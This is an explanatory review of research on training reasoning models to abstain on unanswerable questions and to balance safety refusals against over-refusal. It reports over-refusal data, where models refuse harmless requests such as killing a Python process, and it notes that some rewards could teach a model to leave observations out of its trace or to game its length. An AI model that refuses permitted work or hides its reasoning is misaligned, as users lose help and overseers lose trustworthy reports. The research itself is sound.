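The length term is 0.2 · (0.5 − ℓ) if the model answered an unanswerable question, and 0.2 · (ℓ − 0.5) if it failed to answer an answerable one correctly. For failures of 400, 1,200 and 2,000 tokens, ℓ is 0, 0.5 and 1. The length term is then 0.1, 0 and −0.1 on unanswerable questions, and −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on answerable ones.

Failures on answerable questions include wrongful abstentions. Including the task reward, the total reward for a wrongful abstention is −1.1 after 400 tokens, −1.0 after 1,200 and −0.9 after 2,000, so the model loses less if it reasons longer before abstaining. Gu and colleagues say this half of the term is meant to encourage more complete reasoning before a final answer.

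The incentive is usually weak, because a wrong answer earns about one point more than a wrongful abstention. It matters most when all eight responses to an answerable question are wrongful abstentions in the correct format. Their rewards then differ only in the length term, which GRPO magnifies, so training on that question teaches the model only to take longer before abstaining. But the format rules forbid any reasoning between the conclusion "unanswerable" and the end of the trace, so the extra tokens can only go into judging whether the question is answerable.

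A justified abstention gets no length term, so the reward never pays a model for deliberating longer before it correctly abstains.

### Results of Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and tested them on problems with missing premises and four parts of *AbstentionBench*:

| Measure | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that information was missing | 45.3% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 72.9% |
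| Abstention recall | 18.6% → 88.5% | 21.1% → 72.4% |
| Tokens, unanswerable questions | 2,606 → 349 | 2,839 → 343 |
| Answer rate, answerable questions | 100% → 92.4% | 100% → 94.7% |
| Reported correct rate, answerable questions | 91.8% → 86.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| Tokens, answerable questions | 1,687 → 845 | 2,659 → 810 |

After training, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they detected the problem. In almost all the remaining failures, they didn't detect it.

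The loss of accuracy may be larger than the reported correct rates indicate. These rates appear to measure selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that were answered correctly. The grading procedure set abstentions aside before judging correctness, and one intermediate version of the Qwen model has a correct rate of 89.0% but an answer rate of 76.8%, which is impossible if both are shares of all answerable questions. If so, multiplying the correct rate by the answer rate gives the accuracy over all answerable questions, which fell from 91.8% to about 80% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to about 88% for the Qwen model.

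This loss is hard to blame on the task reward, which is stricter about abstention than Shi and colleagues' reward. Abstaining earns u − (1 − u) on average and answering earns (1 − u) · q, so abstaining is better only when

u > (1 + q) / (2 + q)

That is 66% for a question with q = 0.9 and 52% for one with q = 0.1. The imitation stage is a more likely cause. After that stage alone, the DeepSeek model answered 88.9% of answerable questions and the Qwen model answered 76.8%. Reinforcement learning then brought both rates back up.

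### The contribution of the length term

Gu and colleagues also trained versions without some of the parts. The results on unanswerable questions were:

| Training | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained | DeepSeek: tokens | Qwen: noticed | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 64.7% | 52.7% | 1,765 | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1,202 |
| Imitation stage and length term, no judgment | 67.9% | 61.1% | 800 | 78.0% | 69.2% | 437 |
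| Judge-Then-Solve without length term | 80.5% | 79.7% | 522 | 70.3% | 67.7% | 694 |
| Full Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 |

Adding the length term to the rest of the method raised abstention recall by 8.8 points for the DeepSeek model and 4.7 points for the Qwen model. The DeepSeek model gained 69.9 points in total, so 61.1 of them came without the length term.

The researchers designed the term to make models act on the gaps they notice. But even without the term, the DeepSeek model abstained in 99.1% of the cases where it noticed a gap. Adding the term instead changed how often the model noticed one, and the researchers don't explain why shorter failures would have that effect.

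Despite the bonus for longer failures on answerable questions, traces on these questions became about half as long with the length term, falling from 1,573 to 845 tokens for the DeepSeek model and from 1,658 to 810 for the Qwen model. The pressure to be brief on unanswerable questions probably shortened traces on all questions, since the model has to start each trace before it has identified the question as answerable or unanswerable. Wrongful abstentions rose slightly, from 5.9% to 7.6% for the DeepSeek model and from 4.1% to 5.3% for the Qwen model. These figures give no evidence that the bonus for longer wrongful abstentions led the models to reconsider.

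No version included only one half of the length term, so the results can't separate the effect of rewarding longer failures on answerable questions from the effect of rewarding shorter ones on unanswerable questions. Gu and colleagues also trained each version only once, then tested it three times with different random seeds. Repeating the test measures variation in the responses but not in the training, so a difference of 5 or 9 points between two training runs could be partly luck.

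The baseline's reward is also slightly unclear. The main text describes the simple version of the training as using only the task reward, but an appendix mentions a small length bonus or penalty. A comparison of that version with and without a length term gave mixed results on answerable questions, where the DeepSeek model's traces grew from 1,770 to 2,180 tokens and the Qwen model's shrank from 1,694 to 1,087.

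Training with unanswerable questions did not damage the models' ability to solve hard problems. After the simple version of the training, Qwen solved two more of 450 competition problems at least once in eight attempts, and DeepSeek solved five more. The average Qwen response on these problems fell from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens.

### The SURE reward

Tsvilodub and colleagues proposed a reward that penalizes whatever the model writes after it first mentions that information is missing. They call it SURE, for sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency:

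r = 0.5 + 0.5 · a − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The trace has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. If the trace never mentions it, the last term is 0. These are the rewards for four invented traces:

| Trace | n | k | Reward if a = 1 | Reward if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
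| Mentions the gap early and continues | 40 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Mentions it at the same point and stops | 12 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.417 |
| Mentions it late | 40 | 35 | 0.938 | 0.438 |
| Never mentions it | 40 | none | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The researchers wanted the model to shift from the behavior in the first row to that in the second. But a model that writes all 40 sentences and first mentions a doubt at sentence 35 gets a slightly higher reward than one that stops at sentence 12. SURE could therefore reward a model for reasoning longer before it raises a doubt.

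Two details add to this incentive. To save computation, the judge model looked for mentions of missing information only in the first 1,000 tokens of a trace, so a model lost no reward by first mentioning it later. A model that answers an unanswerable question wrongly receives a reward of 0.5 if it never mentions the missing information, but only 0.125 if it mentions it at sentence 10 of 40. This difference could teach a model to abstain when it notices that information is missing, or to leave that observation out of its trace.

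The models didn't learn to delay mentioning that information was missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that traces became shorter, while the first mention of missing information stayed in about the same place in the three models with about 4 billion parameters and moved earlier in the one with 8 billion. The prompt told the models to stop immediately once they found that something was missing, which may have made stopping easier to learn than delaying. Longer training or a different prompt might lead a model to delay.

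### The baselines for SURE

The researchers also trained the same four models with two simpler rewards. One used only *a*, which rewarded correct answers and correct abstentions regardless of length. The other subtracted 0.0001 for each token beyond a threshold of 200 tokens for the smaller models and 512 for the largest. With the 200-token threshold, a trace of 1,261 tokens loses about 0.11.

| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
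|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

All three rewards improved abstention. The accuracy-only reward did so while shortening traces on unanswerable questions by only 7%, so a change in reasoning length was not necessary. Training on examples that were about 60% unanswerable was enough to improve abstention.

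Both simpler rewards also produced more abstention than SURE on *AbstentionBench*. Excluding subjective questions and those with false premises, the three smaller models had an abstention recall of 69% before training, 77% with SURE, 84% with the length penalty and 85% with the accuracy-only reward. SURE preserved accuracy better, at 72% compared with 64% for the length penalty and 69% for the accuracy-only reward. On grade-school math, the accuracy-only reward did slightly better than SURE on both measures, averaging 76% accuracy against 73% and 71% abstention recall against 69% over all four models.

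SURE's advantage is therefore mainly efficiency. It roughly halves the length of traces on unanswerable questions, with about the same loss of accuracy as the accuracy-only reward. A plain length penalty saves more tokens but loses more correct answers. SURE also requires more computation during training because a judge model reads the traces. For Phi-4-mini, training took 356 GPU-hours with SURE, 302 with the accuracy-only reward and 201 with the length penalty.

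Wrongful abstention is still common. In a separate test, SURE led the Qwen model to abstain on 18.4% of answerable questions. The rate was 33.3% for a method that stopped the original model whenever a classifier judged the question unanswerable.

### Asking the trained models to reason longer

Tsvilodub and colleagues later gave the three smaller models a prompt that called the task very important and asked for detailed reasoning. On unanswerable questions, traces grew by 354 tokens after training with SURE, 341 with the accuracy-only reward, 103 with the length penalty and 293 without training. On answerable questions, they grew by between 91 and 160 tokens.

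This prompt lengthened the traces of models that had already learned to abstain, so it could have been a useful test of whether longer reasoning changes the decision to abstain. But the researchers report only trace lengths for it, not accuracy or abstention recall. They used it to show that the models could still adjust how much they wrote. The prompt also told the models to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so a change in abstention would have been hard to attribute to length. People in the same study took about 13% longer when more points were at stake, and any gain in their accuracy seemed to come from answerable questions.

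### Changing abstention and length separately

Other training methods provide stronger evidence that a model can learn to abstain without a particular change in reasoning length. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single problem for ten steps, without rewarding length or correct answers. The problem asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but omits the rate for the first minutes.

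The model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The copy also sees an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise to abstain. The model writes 32 responses without that instruction, and at each token the method compares the two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ π(v) · log(π(v) / π*(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where π is the model's probability for that token and π* is the copy's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins an invented assumption and one that begins an abstention. If the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the copy gives them 20% and 80%, D is about 0.83. If their probabilities match, D is 0. Training lowers the average of D over the response. Dividing by the response's length keeps long traces from dominating.

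Li and Gu then changed the training problem, with these results for Qwen3-4B on 744 new questions:

| Training problem | Abstention recall | Wrongful abstentions | Tokens, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 0.0% | 4,524 |
| Payphone, first rate missing | 86.1% | 3.2% | 2,117 |
| Payphone, first rate included | 45.8% | 0.0% | 2,067 |
| Five short problems without numbers (average) | 76.7% | 5.4% | 5,001 |

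The two payphone problems, which differ by one sentence, both cut the traces by more than half, but only the unanswerable version improved abstention. The five problems without numbers improved abstention by about 30 points while the traces stayed long on average, though their lengths varied widely and some never ended. Shorter traces are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better abstention.

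The training seems to have made Qwen3-4B less likely to give an unsupported answer when its trace mentioned a missing premise. The rate fell from 42.7% before training to 4.5% afterward. A simple classifier that detected unanswerable questions from the original model's internal values worked equally well on the trained one, which suggests that the model's ability to recognize these questions had hardly changed.

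This approach works only if the model already abstains when instructed to. The study's smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, also did best after four steps and then got worse. Li and Gu warn that further training gradually increases wrongful abstentions on hard science questions.

### A penalty for long failures

Rewarding longer deliberation before abstaining makes sense only if the deliberation might succeed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, designed a reward for the opposite case, where the model should give up early because it can't solve the problem. They sample 16 responses per question. A correct answer receives 1, and a wrong answer receives a penalty proportional to its length. An abstention receives a small reward if none of the 16 responses is correct, and a much larger penalty if at least one is.

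A long wrong answer is therefore penalized more than a short one, whereas Judge-Then-Solve rewards longer failures on answerable questions. Before it starts, the model must also estimate its chance of success and how many tokens it will need, and training pushes both estimates toward zero on questions where every attempt fails.

On a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B abstained after training in 85.7% of its responses to problems it had failed in all 16 attempts before training. It used 92% fewer tokens on those problems, while its responses to problems it had sometimes solved kept 70% of their original length. Across seven benchmarks, the method cut reasoning tokens by 54% and raised accuracy by up to 3.2%.

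A model can fail all 16 attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, this happens about 19% of the time, and the reward then favors abstaining. Abstentions make this more likely because they leave fewer attempts that could succeed. Zhou and colleagues ensure at least one attempt when all 16 responses would abstain, but with only one attempt, a problem the model solves half the time still has a 50% chance of appearing unsolvable.

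### Rewarding better reasoning instead of longer reasoning

A developer who wants a model to consider the evidence before abstaining can reward the content of the trace. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.2-3B, which had to answer questions from a set of documents or state that they didn't contain the answer. A separate ranking model scored how relevant the trace was to the question, and the reward included

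relevance of the trace − relevance of the best single document

If the trace scores 4.2 and the best document scores 3.5, the model gains 0.7. It can't get this gain by only repeating one document.

The comparison below is unusually clean, because the same training ran with and without the relevance term. The figures are averages over four question sets:

| Measure | Original model | Without relevance term | With relevance term |
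|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions, evidence missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrongful abstentions, evidence present | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrongful abstentions, irrelevant documents added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

The relevance term reduced wrong abstentions by 8 to 11 points and correct ones by about 4. It also raised accuracy from 48.5% to 54.4% when all the documents were relevant. Still, both trained models wrongly abstained far more often than the original model. The one trained with the relevance term did so more than half the time on questions that require implicit steps.

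The reward term doesn't include length, but a longer trace can contain more facts and may score as more relevant. Rajapakse and de Rijke capped responses at 500 tokens and don't report how response length changed, so longer reasoning may have contributed to the improvement.

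## Reasoning before refusing unsafe requests

Some reasoning about a request can help a model decide whether to refuse it, but studies that vary the amount of reasoning have found little benefit from adding more. A safety refusal depends on whether fulfilling the request would break a rule, while abstention depends on whether the model can answer it.

### Two error rates

A model can refuse a harmless request or fulfill a harmful one. "How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to answer it. Two rates measure these errors:

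- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
- The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. Many papers call it the attack success rate.

As with the measures of abstention, one rate means little without the other. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) combines them in a score for safety calibration, which has nothing to do with the calibration of confidence:

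safety calibration = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful requests but also 49% of harmless ones, for a score of 0.47. GPT-4.1 Mini, which writes no reasoning trace, refused 90% of harmful requests and about 7% of harmless ones, for a score of 0.83.

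o4-mini looks safer when judged only on harmful requests. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it would be the better choice only if fulfilling a harmful request were more than seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train reasoning models to apply written safety rules. It has four steps:

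1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The company gives the model safety-related requests along with the text of the relevant rules. The model writes traces that refer to those rules, and a judge model that also sees the rules filters the results.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining traces and answers. The model now has to recall the rules itself.
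4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge scores new responses, again with access to the rules.

In one published trace, o1 infers that a user wants to hide payments from the police, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

The reward depends on how well the outcome follows the rules, not on the length of the trace. The simplest rewards for abstaining on unanswerable questions don't depend on length either.

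OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 improved on both error rates. It attributes the improvements to o1 having time to reason and learning the rules directly instead of inferring them from labeled examples. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two factors, because o1 also differs from the other models in its general abilities.

*On Deliberative Alignment*, by thezvi, notes that o1 did somewhat better with more computation. But OpenAI's *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* found cases in which extra computation did not make a model harder to manipulate.

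xAI has taken a similar approach. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model refused far more harmful requests when the prompt included the refusal policy, and reasoning about the policy made its refusals more precise. For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training on traces that reason about the policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests.

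### Reflection before refusal

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model refuses fewer harmless requests if it reflects first. They began by comparing two prompts on five chat models. Both prompts asked for helpful and safe answers, but one also told the model to explain the request step by step before answering it.

| Model | Over-refusal, direct → explain first | Harmful compliance, direct → explain first |
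|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | 52% → 46% | 0% → 1% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 48% → 32% | 2% → 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16% → 6% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% → 6% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% → 7% | 2% → 1% |

All five models refused fewer harmless requests and complied with harmful ones about as often as before. Part of the drop in refusals may come from the words "then answer it", which are an instruction to comply. The harmful requests were easy for these models to recognize, so they are a weak test of whether the prompt also makes a model too willing to help.

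The researchers then fine-tuned 15 models that had no previous safety training and ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each one on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. In one version of the data, the response to a harmful request was only a refusal. In the others, the refusal followed a short reflection written by either the model itself or GPT-4.

With GPT-4's reflections, Llama 2 70B refused 4% of harmless requests on one test, compared with 36% without them. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0% on one set and 1% on another. Self-written reflections may make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. With its own reflections, Gemma 2 9B's compliance rose from 4% to 7% on one set and from 7% to 10% on the other, but it did not rise consistently with GPT-4's reflections.

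Si and colleagues also varied the share of refusals in the training data that included a reflection, using Llama 2 7B. The larger the share, the fewer harmless requests the model refused. When trained without reflections, it refused the question about the Python process as illegal or harmful, but when every refusal in its training data included one, it first wrote a sentence identifying the question as one about a programming operation and then answered it.

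*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests the role of length more directly and finds that the content of training responses mattered more than their length. Models refused the fewest harmless requests when their training responses gave reasons without a refusal statement. Shortening those reasons to one sentence produced only small, mixed changes. The longest responses contained both a refusal statement and reasons, but models trained on them behaved more like models trained on refusal statements alone.

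### Short and long reasoning in training

For reasoning models, the closest comparison comes from Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones, and changed the reasoning in the safe responses. The table gives averages for the four models:

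| Reasoning in the training examples | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Long, from DeepSeek-R1's usual responses | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| Long, with instructions to check for risks and refuse firmly | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Fixed checklist of eight kinds of harm | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| None | 31.5% | 4.8% |

Short reasoning worked about as well as the better kind of long reasoning. The harmful compliance figures come from 50 requests, each tested in its plain form and with two jailbreak methods, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because GPT-4o wrote the short examples and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long ones.

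The two sets of long traces had very different effects. In some of DeepSeek-R1's usual traces, the model rejected the harmful part of a request but wavered over a part that looked innocent, such as playing a character. Removing every other kind of flawed trace from the training data did not improve safety, but removing the wavering traces as well cut harmful compliance from 45% to 21%. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to waver in this way.

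Training on examples without reasoning was usually much less effective, but Qwen3-14B was an exception. After this training, it fulfilled 1.3% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of any version of that model, and refused 4.0% of harmless ones. However, its score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

The harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal. A 7-billion-parameter model refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests without them, depending on the kind of reasoning, and at most 12% with them.

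### Cutting and extending the trace

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) changed how much four open reasoning models reasoned, without retraining them. They gave the models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests and used budget forcing to cut each reasoning trace at various fractions of its natural length or to extend it without adding "Wait".

As Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning reasoned more, they tended to comply more with both safe and unsafe requests, so over-refusal fell but harmful compliance rose. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite trend. Reasoning past the natural end made little further difference for any of the models. The researchers conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that more reasoning improves the balance between the two errors.

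Comparing no reasoning with full reasoning gave a similar result. The model's usual decision stayed the same for 70–97% of requests, and no model clearly improved on both error rates. The benefit of some reasoning therefore appears more clearly when the training examples include it than when it is turned on in a finished model.

One explanation is that the models have largely decided before they write anything. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values at the first token of the reasoning trace. It predicted, with an AUROC of 84–95%, whether the model would eventually refuse. But the decision could also be predictable because the reasoning reliably leads to it, so this result doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless.

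The researchers therefore also sampled eight final responses after each shortened trace. If q is the share of responses that refuse, the disagreement among them is

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. If the model responded directly after the cut, the low average shows that it had a settled preference by then, but not that the rest of the trace could never change it.

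In a third test, the researchers looked for changes of mind in the reasoning text. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between favoring refusal and favoring compliance. The researchers cut the trace before and after each switch and sampled 100 responses at both points. In 71–92% of cases, the refusal rate did not change significantly, so the text can show a change of mind even when the model's decision stays the same.

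Adding the sentence "Let's think about safety first" at the start of the trace did change decisions:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

Si and colleagues had reduced over-refusal by prompting models to explain the request. This sentence increased over-refusal, probably because it brings up danger before the model has reasoned about what the user wants. The harmful compliance rates are high because Ri and colleagues chose difficult requests, many of them written to get around safety training.

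*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to make the safety decision before they begin their chain of thought. The paper reports that the method still causes noticeable over-refusal in some settings.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary versions

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compares five reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of three runs. The scores are for safety calibration:

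| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Reasoning score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better than its non-reasoning counterpart. The two Qwen3 versions are the most closely matched pair because they share a base model. Of these, the reasoning version made more errors of both kinds, but its output limit of 4,000 tokens may have cut off some traces before the model replied, which would affect its score.

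The model with longer traces did not make better decisions when the paper compared DeepSeek-R1 with a smaller model trained to imitate its traces. The smaller model's traces averaged 4,729 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 3,533. Both models refused 8% of harmless requests, but the smaller model refused only 65% of harmful ones, compared with 85% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes the gap to DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, though the difference in model size could also contribute.

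A reasoning model can benefit from its reasoning even if it scores worse than its ordinary counterpart. When prompted to answer directly, o4-mini stopped writing a reasoning trace, and its score fell from 0.45 to 0.22. Gemini 2.5 Flash also stopped, but its score hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.52. The other five models in this test kept reasoning despite the instruction.

### Developers' results

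Developers' tests of commercial models show much lower error rates, partly because many of the requests are easier to judge. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The improvement was slight both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer.

*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports a harmless response rate of 99.78% for Opus 4.5. The model refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1, and extended thinking made these refusals more common. Because the harmless response rate is already near 100%, longer reasoning can barely reduce harmful compliance on this test, but it can still add unnecessary refusals.

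Newer models have improved unevenly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the prompt improved its handling of these requests. These results compare different models, so they don't show how either error rate changes at higher effort settings.

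With GPT-5, OpenAI began training models to give as much help as the safety rules allow, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI calls this approach "safe-completions" and reports that it made responses both safer and more helpful than those of o3, which it had trained to refuse unsafe requests. Such a model can answer part of a request, so a test that records only compliance or refusal will miss some of the difference between good and bad decisions.
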